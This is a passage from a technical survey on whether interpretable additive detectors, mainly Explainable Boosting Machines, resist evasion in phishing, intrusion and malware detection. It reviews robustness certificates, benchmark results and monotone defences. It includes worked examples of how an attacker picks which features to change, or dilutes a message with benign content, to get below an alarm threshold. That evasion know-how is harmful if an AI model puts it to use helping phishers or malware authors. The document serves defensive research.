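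An organisation can keep an EBM's readable tables as private as a neural network's weights. An outsider who sees only which messages get through has the same access to either model.

But the comparison with cryptography is imperfect. A detector has no key that an organisation can replace in minutes if it is stolen, and retraining the detector on similar data will produce similar tables. Reading an EBM also reveals more than copying a black box, because the EBM's tables show exactly how it scores every input, while an attacker who studies a copy can be wrong about the original. When Rawal and colleagues trained several models to imitate Amazon's product rankings, two had the same accuracy of 0.69 but differed in which features mattered.

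An additive model may also be easier to copy, because the attacker has less to learn. Five features with ten bins each have 100,000 possible combinations of values, but an EBM without pair terms needs only 50 table entries and a constant to score them all. In one study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, researchers closely copied a logistic regression model using 100 queries that returned explanations.

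How much a leak matters depends on the features. A phisher gains much more from learning that certain words raise the score than from learning that a long record of visits from inside the organisation lowers a site's score, because such a record is hard to fake. The safest approach is therefore to design and test a detector as if attackers had its tables, and to treat secrecy as an extra that may delay them.

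The organisation can still limit who sees the explanations. An analyst may need every feature's contribution, while an employee needs only a sentence about the suspicious link. Nadeem and colleagues criticise security research because the explanations it gives users and designers are sometimes also exposed to attackers. Disclosure is hardest to control when the organisation publishes a whole model for outsiders to audit, because it can restrict queries to an online service but not what people do with the model's tables after downloading them.

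## Is an additive score easier to push below the threshold?

In an additive detector without pair terms, changing one feature never alters the effect of changing another. An attacker who has the tables can therefore find the best attack by simple arithmetic. The defender can use the same arithmetic before deployment to calculate exactly how low the score of each malicious input can go. For ensembles of deeper trees, no known method finds that lowest score quickly in every case. An additive model can still be either robust or fragile, because how easily the best attack can be calculated doesn't determine how far it lowers the score.

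### The lowest reachable score

Suppose an attacker can change some features of an input, and can set each one without affecting the others. Let *m*ⱼ be the lowest value of the shape function *f*ⱼ among the values the attacker can give feature *j*, including its current value. The lowest score the attacker can reach is

*b*₀ + Σ *m*ⱼ.

No reachable score is lower, because no term can fall below its own *m*ⱼ. The attacker can reach this score by choosing the best value for each feature separately. A feature the attacker can't change keeps its current contribution.

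The drop for feature *j*, *d*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *m*ⱼ, is the most that changing the feature can lower the score. If the attacker can change at most *k* features, the lowest reachable score is the current score minus the sum of the *k* largest drops.

Take the phishing email that the EBM scored at 1.2 without its pair term, and suppose the alarm threshold is 0. The phisher has only a two-day-old domain and wants to keep the brand name in the address, but can shorten the address and change the number of links.

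| Term | Current value | Lowest reachable value | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Domain age | +2.2 | +2.2 | 0 |
| Brand name in the address | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Address length | +0.7 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
| Number of links | +0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.2 | −1.0 | 2.2 |

Changing the address length alone lowers the score to −0.1, just enough to prevent the alarm. Changing only the links lowers it to 0.3, so the email still raises an alarm. Changing both features lowers it to −1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27.

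The most important features in an explanation are not always the most useful ones for an attacker to change. The brand name adds 0.9 to this email's score, and the address length adds 0.7. But the table entry for an address without a brand name is −0.1, so removing the brand name would lower the score by only 1.0, while changing the address length would lower it by 1.3.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that changing features in order of drop, largest first, also reverses a decision with the fewest changes. If the *k* largest drops are not enough, no other *k* drops can be, because their total is no larger. The method needs a short list of possible values for each feature, which an EBM has because its tables are divided into bins. For neural networks and tree ensembles, finding the fewest changes is NP-complete even when each feature has only a few possible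 values, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Guaranteeing an alarm

Suppose a second email is the same except that its domain is an hour old, for which the domain-age table gives +3.4. Its score is 2.4. By changing both the address length and the links, the phisher can bring the score no lower than 0.2, which is still above the threshold, because the fixed terms add up to 1.3 and the two changed terms can subtract at most 1.1.

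This calculation is a certificate of robustness, a proof that no permitted change to the email can prevent the alarm, even if the change comes from an attack nobody has thought of yet. Testing a model against a particular attack can't prove this. XGBoost, for example, looked highly robust against an attack based on slopes but did badly against random search.

The defender can repeat the calculation for every malicious input in a test set. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 phishing emails, and 600 of those 900 have certificates. Its recall is 90% without an attack and can't fall below 60% under any permitted attack. If the features are independent, the best attack would reduce recall to exactly 60%.

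A certificate depends on its assumptions about what the attacker can change. If the phisher waits two days before sending the second email, the domain-age contribution falls to 2.2 and the lowest reachable score returns to −1.0. Certificates are more dependable when the fixed terms measure things that are hard to fake.

Features often depend on each other. For example, an address that contains a long brand name can't be very short. The certificate is still valid, because a real attacker has fewer options than the calculation allows. But a calculated score below the threshold no longer proves that evasion is possible, since no email may be able to have the combination of feature values that produces it.

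Limits on the number of changes need more care, because one action can alter several features. Replacing a link can change the domain age, the address length and the brand name at once, and a certificate against changes to any one feature wouldn't cover this. To cover such cases, the defender can group features that a single action can change and count each group as one change.

The same arithmetic can also show an analyst the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, whatever values the others take. Bassan and colleagues give a fast method for finding such a set. Suppose the domain-age table can go as low as −0.8, so that the drops for the first email are 3.0 for domain age, 1.3 for address length, 1.0 for the brand name and 0.9 for links. The email's score is 1.2, so the drops for features outside the set can total at most 1.2. One smallest set is domain age, address length and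 brand name. An analyst could conclude that these three facts are enough for an alarm, however many links the email has. A list of the largest contributions doesn't provide that guarantee.

### Limits on the size of the changes

Research on boosted stumps applies directly to these models. A stump is a decision tree with only one test, so a sum of stumps has the same form as an EBM without pair terms.

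Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, scale each feature to run from 0 to 1 and consider an attacker who can move every feature by up to ε in either direction. Because the limit applies to each feature separately, the algorithm can find the lowest step within reach on each feature's curve and add up the results. It has to check every step in the range because the lowest may not be at either end. For *T* stumps, this takes time proportional to at most *T* log *T*, including sorting their thresholds.

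Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, show how the difficulty depends on the way one measures the attacker's changes:

| Limit on the attacker | Finding the exact lowest score for stumps |
|---|---|
| Number of features changed | Fast: take the largest drops |
| Size of the change to each feature | Fast: treat each feature separately |
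| Total size of all the changes | NP-complete |

The problem is also NP-complete for other measures that combine the sizes of the changes, such as straight-line distance. A shared budget means that spending more on one feature leaves less for the others. Suppose the phisher has a budget of 10, and this time would also consider giving up the brand name:

| Change | Cost | Drop | Drop per unit of cost |
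|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the address | 6 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| Remove the brand name | 5 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Change the number of links | 5 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Shortening the address lowers the score most, both in total and per unit of budget, but it leaves too little budget for either of the other changes. Removing the brand name and changing the links together use the full budget of 10 and lower the score by 1.9. A tester who always took the best remaining change would therefore report a lowest score of −0.1 when −0.7 is reachable. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, and Wang and colleagues use it to prove their result.

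In practice the difficulty is manageable. Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small steps and work through the features one at a time, recording the lowest score an attacker can reach with each amount of the budget. They round in the attacker's favour, so the method may fail to certify a robust input but never certifies a fragile one. In tests on five datasets, with ensembles of only 20 stumps each, the share of inputs it could not certify was within 0.1 percentage points of an exact solver's figure, and the method ran 40 to 120 times faster.

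### Why deeper trees are harder to check

In an ensemble of deeper trees, the value of a feature that lowers the score most can depend on the other features. A short address might lower one tree's output but raise another's, the latter only if the email has many links. In an additive model, trees that test only address length can also conflict, but their sum is a single curve with a clear lowest point.

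*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that finding an input with a score on the desired side of zero is NP-complete for tree ensembles. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It turns each condition into a small tree that returns 1 if the condition holds and a large negative number if it doesn't. The total is positive only when every condition holds, so a fast method for finding inputs with positive scores would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Wang and colleagues note that the difficulty begins with trees two tests deep.

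This worst-case result doesn't protect any particular detector. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) describes how an integer-programming solver can find the smallest change that evades a tree ensemble, or prove that no such change exists. In *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) translate the trees and the attacker's limits into a logical formula and use a solver to search for a counterexample. Both methods can give exact answers, but their running time can grow quickly with model size.

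A faster approach is to compute a cautious lower bound on the score. Andriushchenko and Hein find the lowest-scoring leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and add up those leaves. The true lowest score can't be below this total, but it may be well above it, because reaching all of those leaves together might require a feature to have two values at once. They measured the robust error, the share of test inputs that the model already gets wrong or could get wrong after a permitted change. For ordinary boosted trees on one biological dataset, the bound gave a robust error of 47.1%, compared with an exact figure of 37.6%. For trees trained to withstand such changes, the bound was within half a percentage point of the exact figure on all eight datasets.

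Another option is to train trees that are easier to check. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) keep the thresholds in different trees far enough apart that an attacker can exploit each feature in at most one tree. The attack then splits into separate attacks on individual trees, much as an attack on a GAM splits by feature. Exact checking becomes fast when the limit is on how much each feature can change. It remains NP-hard under the other limits they consider, but their algorithm for those cases performs well in practice. A person still can't read such an ensemble, so fast verification doesn't require a glass-box model.

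### What pair terms change

With its pair term, the EBM scored the first email at 1.7. That term depends on domain age and the brand name, which the phisher cannot change in the original example, so its contribution stays at 0.5 and the calculation is still exact. Changing the address length lowers the score to 0.4, and changing both features the phisher can change lowers it to −0.5, so the phisher now needs two changes instead of one.

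The calculation breaks down when the attacker can change a feature that appears in several terms. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give a small example, in which the attacker can change one feature that appears in two pair tables:

| Value of the feature | First table | Second table | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

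The score is 1 whatever the attacker does. Adding the lowest entry from each table gives −4, but that would require the feature to be 0 and 1 at the same time. The true score can't be lower than this sum of separate minimums, but the bound can be far too low. The alarm is guaranteed if the bound is above the threshold; otherwise, the defender still doesn't know whether the attacker can avoid it.

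Refaeli and colleagues make the calculation exact again by merging features that share a term, directly or through other features, into one group. The groups share no terms, so the lowest score is the constant plus the sum of the groups' minimums. With 64 bins per feature, a group of two has 4,096 combinations to check and a group of three has 262,144. Larger groups quickly become impractical to search, and an EBM with 30 features and InterpretML's default of 90 pair tables would probably have nearly all its features in one group.

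Some large groups are still easy to check. If every pair table includes domain age, the tester can fix domain age at each of its values in turn and use the simple method on the rest of the model, which is then additive. But no known shortcut works for every arrangement of pairs. Suppose each feature has two possible values and each pair table subtracts 1 when its two features differ. Finding the lowest score means dividing the features into two groups so that as many pairs as possible are split between them. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, so even pair terms are enough to make exact checking hard in general.

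An engineer can avoid the problem by choosing pairs that keep the groups small. Refaeli and colleagues trained additive models on nine datasets, once with every possible pair and once with restricted pairs. The restricted models' accuracy ranged from 1.1 percentage points lower to 1.6 points higher. Their models used small neural networks as terms, so the effect on an EBM could differ, but the result suggests that keeping groups small doesn't have to reduce accuracy much.

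### Cancelling malicious evidence

In a sum with negative terms, benign evidence offsets malicious evidence. This is useful when the benign evidence is genuine, because a reputable sending network should count in a message's favour. But an attacker can often add benign-looking content without affecting the malicious part, and so may get below the threshold without removing anything suspicious.

Suppose a linear spam filter gives a scam message a score of 3.0, and several hundred ordinary words each subtract 0.1. Adding 31 of those words to the message would lower its score to −0.1, even though every suspicious word remains. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace this weakness to Lowd and Meek, who showed more than twenty years ago that spammers could evade filters by adding a few "good words" associated with legitimate email.

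Researchers have since found the same weakness in other detectors. Herzog and colleagues describe how Liang and colleagues evaded the phishing-page classifier then used in Google Chrome by adding features associated with benign pages. Šrndić and Laskov added content to malicious PDF files, which lowered their scores from the detector PDFRATE from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

Dilution can also work against black-box models. Herzog and colleagues point out that when the inputs are yes-or-no features, the first layer of a standard neural network also adds up a contribution from each feature present. Added features can therefore offset malicious ones before the later layers process them. Boosted trees add up their leaf values, so extra content can lower their total too.

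For a GAM, the defender can calculate the most that dilution could lower the score by summing the drops for the features that the attacker can change by adding content. A filter with 10,000 word features may have thousands of small negative terms that the attacker can add. An EBM with 30 measured quantities has far fewer, and each curve can lower the score only once. But its features can still hide evidence before the model scores them. If one feature is the share of links that lead to new domains, adding ordinary links lowers that share while the malicious link stays in place.

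Making the model monotone, as Herzog and colleagues do for Android malware, prevents added features from lowering the score.

### Readable models can be fragile

Andriushchenko and Hein showed by exact calculation that ordinary boosted stumps can be extremely fragile. They compared these with boosted trees up to four tests deep, and with stumps trained to minimise the loss under the worst permitted change. The table shows results for three of their eight datasets.

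| Dataset | Largest change per feature | Robust error, ordinary stumps | Robust error, ordinary trees | Robust error, robustly trained stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 98.5% | 81.0% | 10.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 54.5% | 55.2% | 31.8% |
| RNA | 0.025 | 42.8% | 37.6% | 22.6% |

On the breast cancer data, the ordinary stumps misclassified only 2.9% of unaltered inputs, but small changes could make them misclassify nearly every input. An engineer could not have learned this from the error rate on unaltered inputs.

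Ordinary stumps had a higher robust error than ordinary trees on six of the eight datasets, and with robust training, stumps did worse than trees on seven. Additive models were therefore usually somewhat easier to push across the threshold in these tests, but the training method often mattered much more than the model type. None of the datasets came from security, and five contained images, for which additive models are not well suited.

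A plot can reveal some of this fragility. In a model that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s, Andriushchenko and Hein found that ordinary boosted trees often set pixel thresholds just above 0 or just below 1. Most pixels in these images are exactly 0 or 1, so a small change could push them across a threshold. Robust training moved nearly all the thresholds to between 0.3 and 0.7. An engineer could look for the same problem in an EBM by checking whether a curve falls sharply just beyond the values typical of attacks.

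Robustness against one kind of change doesn't imply robustness against another. Wang and colleagues tested stumps trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's robust method against an attacker who could set a single feature to any value. The robust error was 95.6% on the breast cancer data and 100% on the diabetes data. It was only 4.5% for a model distinguishing handwritten 1s from 5s, probably because one pixel among hundreds matters little. Some of these changes might be impossible in practice, so the high figures could overstate the danger.

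The stump models in these tests are all additive, so a person can plot and check the curves of a fragile model as easily as those of a robust one. The additive form let the researchers measure robustness exactly, but it did not make the models robust.

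## What happened when Explainable Boosting Machines were attacked in tests?

In published tests, EBMs that detect network intrusions were about as easy to evade as black-box tree ensembles. Without training on altered examples, they missed nearly every altered attack on two of three datasets. This training restored much of their recall, but random forests and XGBoost usually did better. These results come from one research team and one attack method, and they depend heavily on which features the detector uses and how far the attacker can change them.

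### The intrusion benchmark

Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, compared an EBM with a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM. Each input was a flow, a summary of one connection between a client and a server. The flows came from three datasets:

| Dataset | Benign flows | Malicious flows | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
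| CICIDS2017 | 872,105 | 266,507 | Two days of traffic on a test network |
| Corrected CICIDS2017 | 638,432 | 106,538 | The same types of attack, with errors repaired |
| HIKARI | 214,904 | 13,349 | More recent attacks, with encrypted traffic |

All four models used the same 24 timing features, which describe the gaps between packets, how long a connection was active or idle, and how fast each side sent bulk data. The researchers trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

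The attacker in these tests knows which features the detector uses and can see its verdicts, but not its internal workings. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, designed the attack method to keep altered flows realistic. Each numeric value must stay within the range recorded for its class, and features that depend on one another can change only to combinations found in the data. The benchmark allowed at most 15 rounds of changes, because more attempts might alert the people watching the network.

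These limits don't guarantee that an altered attack still works. The benchmark groups all malicious flows into one class, although some flood a server with traffic and others guess passwords. A flood altered to have the slow timing of a password-guessing attack could stay within the class's range but would no longer flood the server. Some of the successes may therefore not count as evasion.

The researchers trained each model in two ways. Ordinary training used the original flows. Adversarial training added a slightly altered copy of each malicious flow. The table shows each model's recall under attack, in percent:

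| Dataset | Training | EBM | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Adversarial | 60.08 | 74.12 | 76.50 | 73.05 |
| Corrected CICIDS2017 | Ordinary | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| | Adversarial | 95.02 | 99.08 | 99.64 | 86.10 |
| HIKARI | Ordinary | 14.86 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| | Adversarial | 46.14 | 69.46 | 44.72 | 15.63 |

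Before the attack, the ordinary models had a recall of about 88% on CICIDS2017, over 99% on the corrected version and 72% on HIKARI. The attack reduced recall to almost zero in every case except the EBM on HIKARI. There, 79% of the attacks that the EBM had previously detected got through. This attack success rate was above 99% for the other three models.

With adversarial training, attacks on the EBM succeeded 22%, 5% and 36% of the time on the three datasets, while attacks on the random forest succeeded at most 3% of the time on each. The EBM was more robust than LightGBM on two datasets and slightly more robust than XGBoost on one. Adversarial training can make an additive model much more robust, but in this benchmark the EBM was no more robust than the black boxes overall.

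Adversarial training also lowered recall on unaltered attacks in CICIDS2017, from 88% to 77% for the EBM and by 11 to 14 points for the other models. Vitorino and colleagues conclude that performance on regular traffic did not suffer, but this holds only for the other two datasets, where recall fell by less than a point. False positive rates on CICIDS2017 fell too, from about 2.8% to between 0.2% and 0.4%. A higher alarm threshold would also have lowered both recall and the false positive rate.

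### Why high precision did not mean robustness

The paper highlights the EBM's precision of 98.84% under attack on HIKARI and infers that the detectors caught more than half of the altered attacks. The recall figures contradict this. The HIKARI test set contained about 4,005 malicious flows, which allows a reconstruction of the ordinary EBM's results:

| | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
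| Attacks detected | 2,884 | 595 |
| Attacks missed | 1,121 | 3,410 |
| False alarms | 7 | 7 |
| Precision | 99.76% | 98.84% |
| Recall | 72.01% | 14.86% |

Missed attacks don't directly affect precision. The attacker altered only malicious flows, so the seven false alarms remained. The detector lost 2,289 correct alarms, but nearly all of its remaining alarms were correct, so to an analyst the network would just look quieter.

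XGBoost is an even clearer example. Its precision under attack was 58.33%, which corresponds to 7 correct alarms out of 12. It detected only 7 of the 4,005 attacks.

### Errors in the data

CICIDS2017 has extensive known errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets and features, incoherent timestamps, labelling problems and wrongly constructed flows. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) describes a timing-related flaw that caused the software that turned raw packets into flows to end connections incorrectly. A flow that ends in the wrong place has the wrong duration and may have the wrong gaps between packets, and the benchmark's features measure both.

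Correcting the data raised the ordinary EBM's recall on unaltered attacks from 88% to almost 100%, and the adversarially trained EBM's recall under attack from 60% to 95%. Vitorino and colleagues later questioned whether such near-perfect results were realistic. They suspected that the corrections had removed some varieties of attack and made the task too easy.

Duplicate flows can also make a test too easy by rewarding models that memorise. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, dropped addresses, ports and times from a corrected release and found that about 18% of the usable flows were exact copies of others. The benchmark paper mentions removing rows with missing data but not removing duplicates.

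The benchmark's figures for the corrected dataset are also inconsistent. When a detector misses nearly every attack and raises few false alarms, its accuracy is almost equal to the benign share of the test set. The stated class sizes make that share 85.7%, but all four ordinary models had an accuracy of about 64.2% under attack, which would fit a test set with 35.7% malicious flows. Combining 30% of the benign flows with all 106,538 malicious ones gives exactly this malicious share, so 106,538 may be the number of malicious flows in the test set, not in the whole dataset. The discrepancy affects accuracy and precision but not the comparison of recall, because recall doesn't depend on the mix of classes.

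### A repeat with different features

The only published repeat with an EBM appears to be by the same team. Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection*, kept the models and the attack method but added a second set of features. They ranked the available features by five methods and kept those that every method considered relevant, 26 for the CICIDS2017 datasets and 22 for HIKARI. Many still describe timing, but the new sets also include features such as connection flags and the amount of data sent. Recall under attack, in percent, changed a great deal:

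| Dataset | Training | EBM | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | Ordinary | 12.43 | 45.79 | 8.15 | 33.25 |
| | Adversarial | 96.90 | 96.44 | 97.60 | 97.09 |
| Corrected CICIDS2017 | Ordinary | 8.98 | 0.52 | 5.45 | 13.05 |
| | Adversarial | 99.07 | 91.40 | 99.29 | 99.49 |
| HIKARI | Ordinary | 40.10 | 5.49 | 51.36 | 49.39 |
| | Adversarial | 72.58 | 73.56 | 73.68 | 73.91 |

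Without the timing features, XGBoost and LightGBM both overtook the ordinary EBM on HIKARI. With adversarial training, the EBM's gap behind XGBoost on CICIDS2017 shrank from 16 points to less than one. Changing the features improved the EBM's robustness much more than replacing it with a black box would have.

One possible reason is that some of the new features are harder to change without breaking the attack's constraints, so more of the evidence remains. The study didn't test this, but *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found something similar for phishing. Linear models, bagged trees and boosted trees all had the same median evasion cost, and successful evasions relied on a few features that were easy to change.

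The repeat also included an older release of HIKARI, on which adversarial training failed. With ordinary training, no model detected more than a quarter of the unaltered attacks. After adversarial training, the EBM detected less than 3% of them and the others less than 0.2%. Vitorino and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may be the wrong defence when a model already performs poorly on regular traffic.

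Retraining on altered inputs can also lower the accuracy of a model that already does well under attack. Rajhans and Khawarey retrained tree ensembles on altered phishing addresses and measured their average accuracy over a range of attack sizes. XGBoost's average rose from 0.37 to 0.76, but the random forest's fell from 0.77 to 0.72.

### The same models can look invulnerable

Zaro also attacked random forests and XGBoost on corrected CICIDS2017 data. Without adversarial training, the models detected about 99.7% of altered attacks. In the benchmark, the same types of model detected almost none. The difference is probably due to what the attacker could change.

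| | Vitorino and colleagues, timing features | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Features the detector uses | 24, all related to timing | 82, of many kinds |
| Limits on the attacker | Values must stay within the range for malicious flows | Only 42 features can change, and a typical one can at most roughly double |
| XGBoost's recall under attack | 0.01% | 99.7% |

By default, the method in the benchmark changes a feature by at least a tenth of its range. If the gaps between packets in malicious flows range from almost zero to 100 seconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds could become 10 seconds. In Zaro's main test, the same gap could grow only to about 20 milliseconds. The attacker there also couldn't change the server's replies or the connection flags. Zaro suspects that the tree ensembles rely on these fixed features, but hasn't verified this.

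Zaro used an exact solver on a sample of attacks and proved that, for at least 99.8% of them, no permitted change would let them evade either tree ensemble, so the high recall was not the result of a weak attack. Like the certificates for additive models, this guarantee holds only if the attacker obeys the limits.

It also provides little evidence of how well models detect new kinds of attack. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, XGBoost detected only 40% of that family on average, and the random forest detected 76%.

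The choice of attack method can matter as much as the limits. Pereira, Gouveia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust and Interpretable Magecart Malware Detection*, tested several methods on detectors of scripts that steal card details from online shops. The team, which shares several members with the benchmark's, did not test an EBM but did test two simpler additive models:

| Attack method | Logistic regression, recall | Naive Bayes, recall |
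|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, which uses only the detector's verdicts | 94% | 97% |
| The method from the EBM benchmark | 14% | 0% |

The test appears, from the recall figures, to have contained only 63 malicious scripts, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. Testing with HopSkipJump alone would have made both models look robust. Slope-based attacks would also make an EBM look more robust than it is.

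### An interpretable model that resisted better

Outside security, *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) found that an interpretable neural network was more robust than two black-box networks. All three rate emotions such as tension and tenderness in film music. The interpretable network first estimates seven qualities that a listener can recognise, including melodiousness and dissonance, then calculates each emotion's rating as a weighted sum of the seven. One of the black-box networks had the same layers but had not learned to estimate these qualities.

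The researchers trained each network ten times and attacked it with tiny changes to the input, calculated with full access to the network. The interpretable network's error grew much less than that of the black boxes, and it was about as robust as adversarially trained black boxes. Its ratings of unaltered music were somewhat less accurate, with an average correlation with human ratings of 0.67, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the two black boxes.

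The interpretable network may have been more robust because of its extra training data rather than its interpretability. It learned the seven qualities from 5,000 clips, while the black boxes trained on only 360. Hoedt and colleagues also caution that they studied only one model and one task.

The result would be a poor guide to security even if interpretability were the cause. The changes to the music had to be tiny, but a phisher can rewrite an entire email as long as it still deceives the reader. The interpretable network also uses a black box to turn sound into the seven qualities, whereas an EBM works directly on measured features. And the attack follows slopes, which an EBM's curves don't have.

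### What the tests leave out

Both EBM studies used the same attack method, which makes partly random changes and does not use the EBM's tables. The ordinary EBM still detected 595 altered attacks on HIKARI, but nobody knows whether these were impossible to hide or the method ran out of rounds. For an EBM without pair terms, robustness certificates could have settled this for many of the flows.

The papers don't report whether their EBMs had pair terms, which could make evasion either easier or harder. Testing the same EBM with and without them would show which. The settings were also unusual. In the first study, each small tree could have 7 to 15 leaves and the learning rate was 0.1, while InterpretML's current defaults are 2 leaves and a learning rate of 0.015. Curves built from fewer, larger steps may be rougher, with more sudden drops for an attacker to exploit.

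Neither study reports how much its results vary across random seeds for the training and the attack. In Zaro's tests, a small neural network's recall under the strongest attack ranged from 7% to 32% over five seeds. If an EBM's results vary as much, its 14.86% on HIKARI could be mostly luck, and so could its lead of 1.4 points over XGBoost after adversarial training.

The attacks also changed numbers in a table rather than network traffic. Zaro checked whether altered flows still obeyed simple arithmetic, such as bytes per second equaling total bytes divided by duration. Depending on the attack, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke such a rule. Recalculating the dependent features made little difference to the results, but it didn't guarantee that any real sequence of packets could produce the altered flows. To find out, a tester would have to alter the attack itself, send it over a network,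 confirm that it still works, and have the EBM score the resulting traffic.

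## Can a glass-box detector be made hard to evade, and at what cost?

Engineers can build a readable detector that no attacker can evade just by adding content. An EBM has this property if raising a feature never lowers the score in any of its curves or pair tables. The loss in detection varies widely. When researchers imposed the same restriction on boosted trees, recall fell by 0.3 percentage points for spam accounts on Twitter but by 13 points for Windows malware, where they also dropped many features. The guarantee fails if the attacker can remove evidence as well as add to it.

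### Why additions cannot lower a monotone score

In a monotone model, raising a feature value can never lower the malicious score *s*. Formally, if every feature of an input *x*′ is at least as high as the same feature of *x*, then *s*(*x*′) ≥ *s*(*x*).

Suppose a monotone detector flags a malicious file with features *x* because its score *s*(*x*) is at least the threshold *t*. An attacker then adds content, which changes the features to *x*′. If additions can raise features but never lower them, then *s*(*x*′) ≥ *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, so the detector still flags the file. This holds no matter how much content the attacker adds or how much they know about the model.

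*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same argument to detectors that monitor a program as it runs. Each new line in the execution log can raise the malicious score but never lower it, so harmless activity can't hide an attack, and the detector never has to withdraw an alarm as the log grows.

A GAM without pair terms is monotone exactly when no shape function ever slopes downwards, because changing one feature affects the score only through that feature's curve. An engineer can check this by looking at the plots.

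Pair terms complicate the check. Suppose the curve for the number of links rises by 0.4 between five and seven links, but a pair table falls by 0.5 over the same range for recent domains. Adding two links to an email with five links and a recent domain then lowers its score by 0.1, although the curve slopes upwards.

Checking whether an EBM with many pair terms is monotone is quick, even though finding its lowest reachable score can be very hard. When one feature moves up by one bin, each pair table that includes it depends on a different second feature. The engineer can therefore find the worst change in each table separately and add these to the change in the feature's own curve. If the total is never negative for any feature or bin, the model is monotone.

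### Making an EBM monotone

InterpretML's function for making a trained curve move in only one direction uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. Suppose a malware detector has learned this table for the number of sections in a program file:

| Sections | Training files | Original contribution | Repaired contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 6,000 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
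| 6–8 | 300 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 9–11 | 100 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 12 or more | 50 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

Before the repair, adding a ninth section to a file lowered its score by 0.4. The repair replaces the two out-of-order values with their average, weighted by the number of training files, so the extra section no longer helps the attacker. Like other edits to a curve, the repair does not change pair terms, so InterpretML's guidance is to leave out any pair that includes a feature that must be monotone.

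The engineer can instead impose the restriction during training, but a correlated feature may then undo it. In the online discussion *Monotone models*, Rich Caruana, one of the EBM's developers, describes a dataset that contains the same feature twice, with only one copy restricted. In a detector, added content would raise the value of both copies, and the unrestricted copy could still lower the overall score.

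A security guarantee has to cover every feature an attacker can raise by adding content. Caruana says training with restrictions is best when all the features need them. When only a few do, the developers usually recommend repairing the curves after training.

### The detection given up on Windows malware

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues chose features according to how attackers can change them. A feature is safe to use if an attacker can easily change it in only one direction, or not at all. For example, malware authors can easily make a program import extra library functions, but removing an import may break the program. The researchers dropped features that attackers can easily change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They kept 8 of 13 feature categories, about 100,000 of 200,000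 features.

They also redefined some features to make them safe. An attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can rarely add one, so the feature became 1 if the company had *not* signed the program. This lets a monotone model count a genuine signature in a program's favour. A program can load the same library in two ways, and switching between them would lower one feature and raise another, so the researchers merged the two features.

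The data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and covered 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. On each of five dates, the researchers trained boosted trees on earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. Ordinary trees with all the features averaged 74.6% recall at a 0.9% false positive rate, while monotone trees with only the safe features averaged 61.9% at 1.0%. The gap in recall ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the five dates. Incer and colleagues call this gap the "cost of security", but it combines the recall lost by dropping features with the recall lost by making the model monotone.

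They recovered most of the loss by running both detectors and raising an alarm if either one did. Each detector needed a higher threshold because the false alarms from the two add up. In one combination, the monotone detector caught 56% of malware and the ordinary one caught another 17%, for a total of 73% at a false positive rate of about 1%.

Which arrangement is best depends on how many attackers try to evade detection. The table shows recall if every altered program gets past the ordinary detector and none gets past the monotone one:

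| Share of malware altered | Ordinary | Monotone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 62% | 73% |
| 10% | 67% | 62% | 71% |
| 50% | 37% | 62% | 65% |
| All | 0% | 62% | 56% |

On these assumptions, the monotone detector catches more malware than the ordinary one once attackers alter about one in six malicious programs. The combination catches more than the ordinary detector once about 2% of malware is altered, and more than the monotone one until about two-thirds is altered. It also suits a glass-box design because, if both detectors are EBMs, an analyst can read the reasons for an alarm from whichever one raised it.

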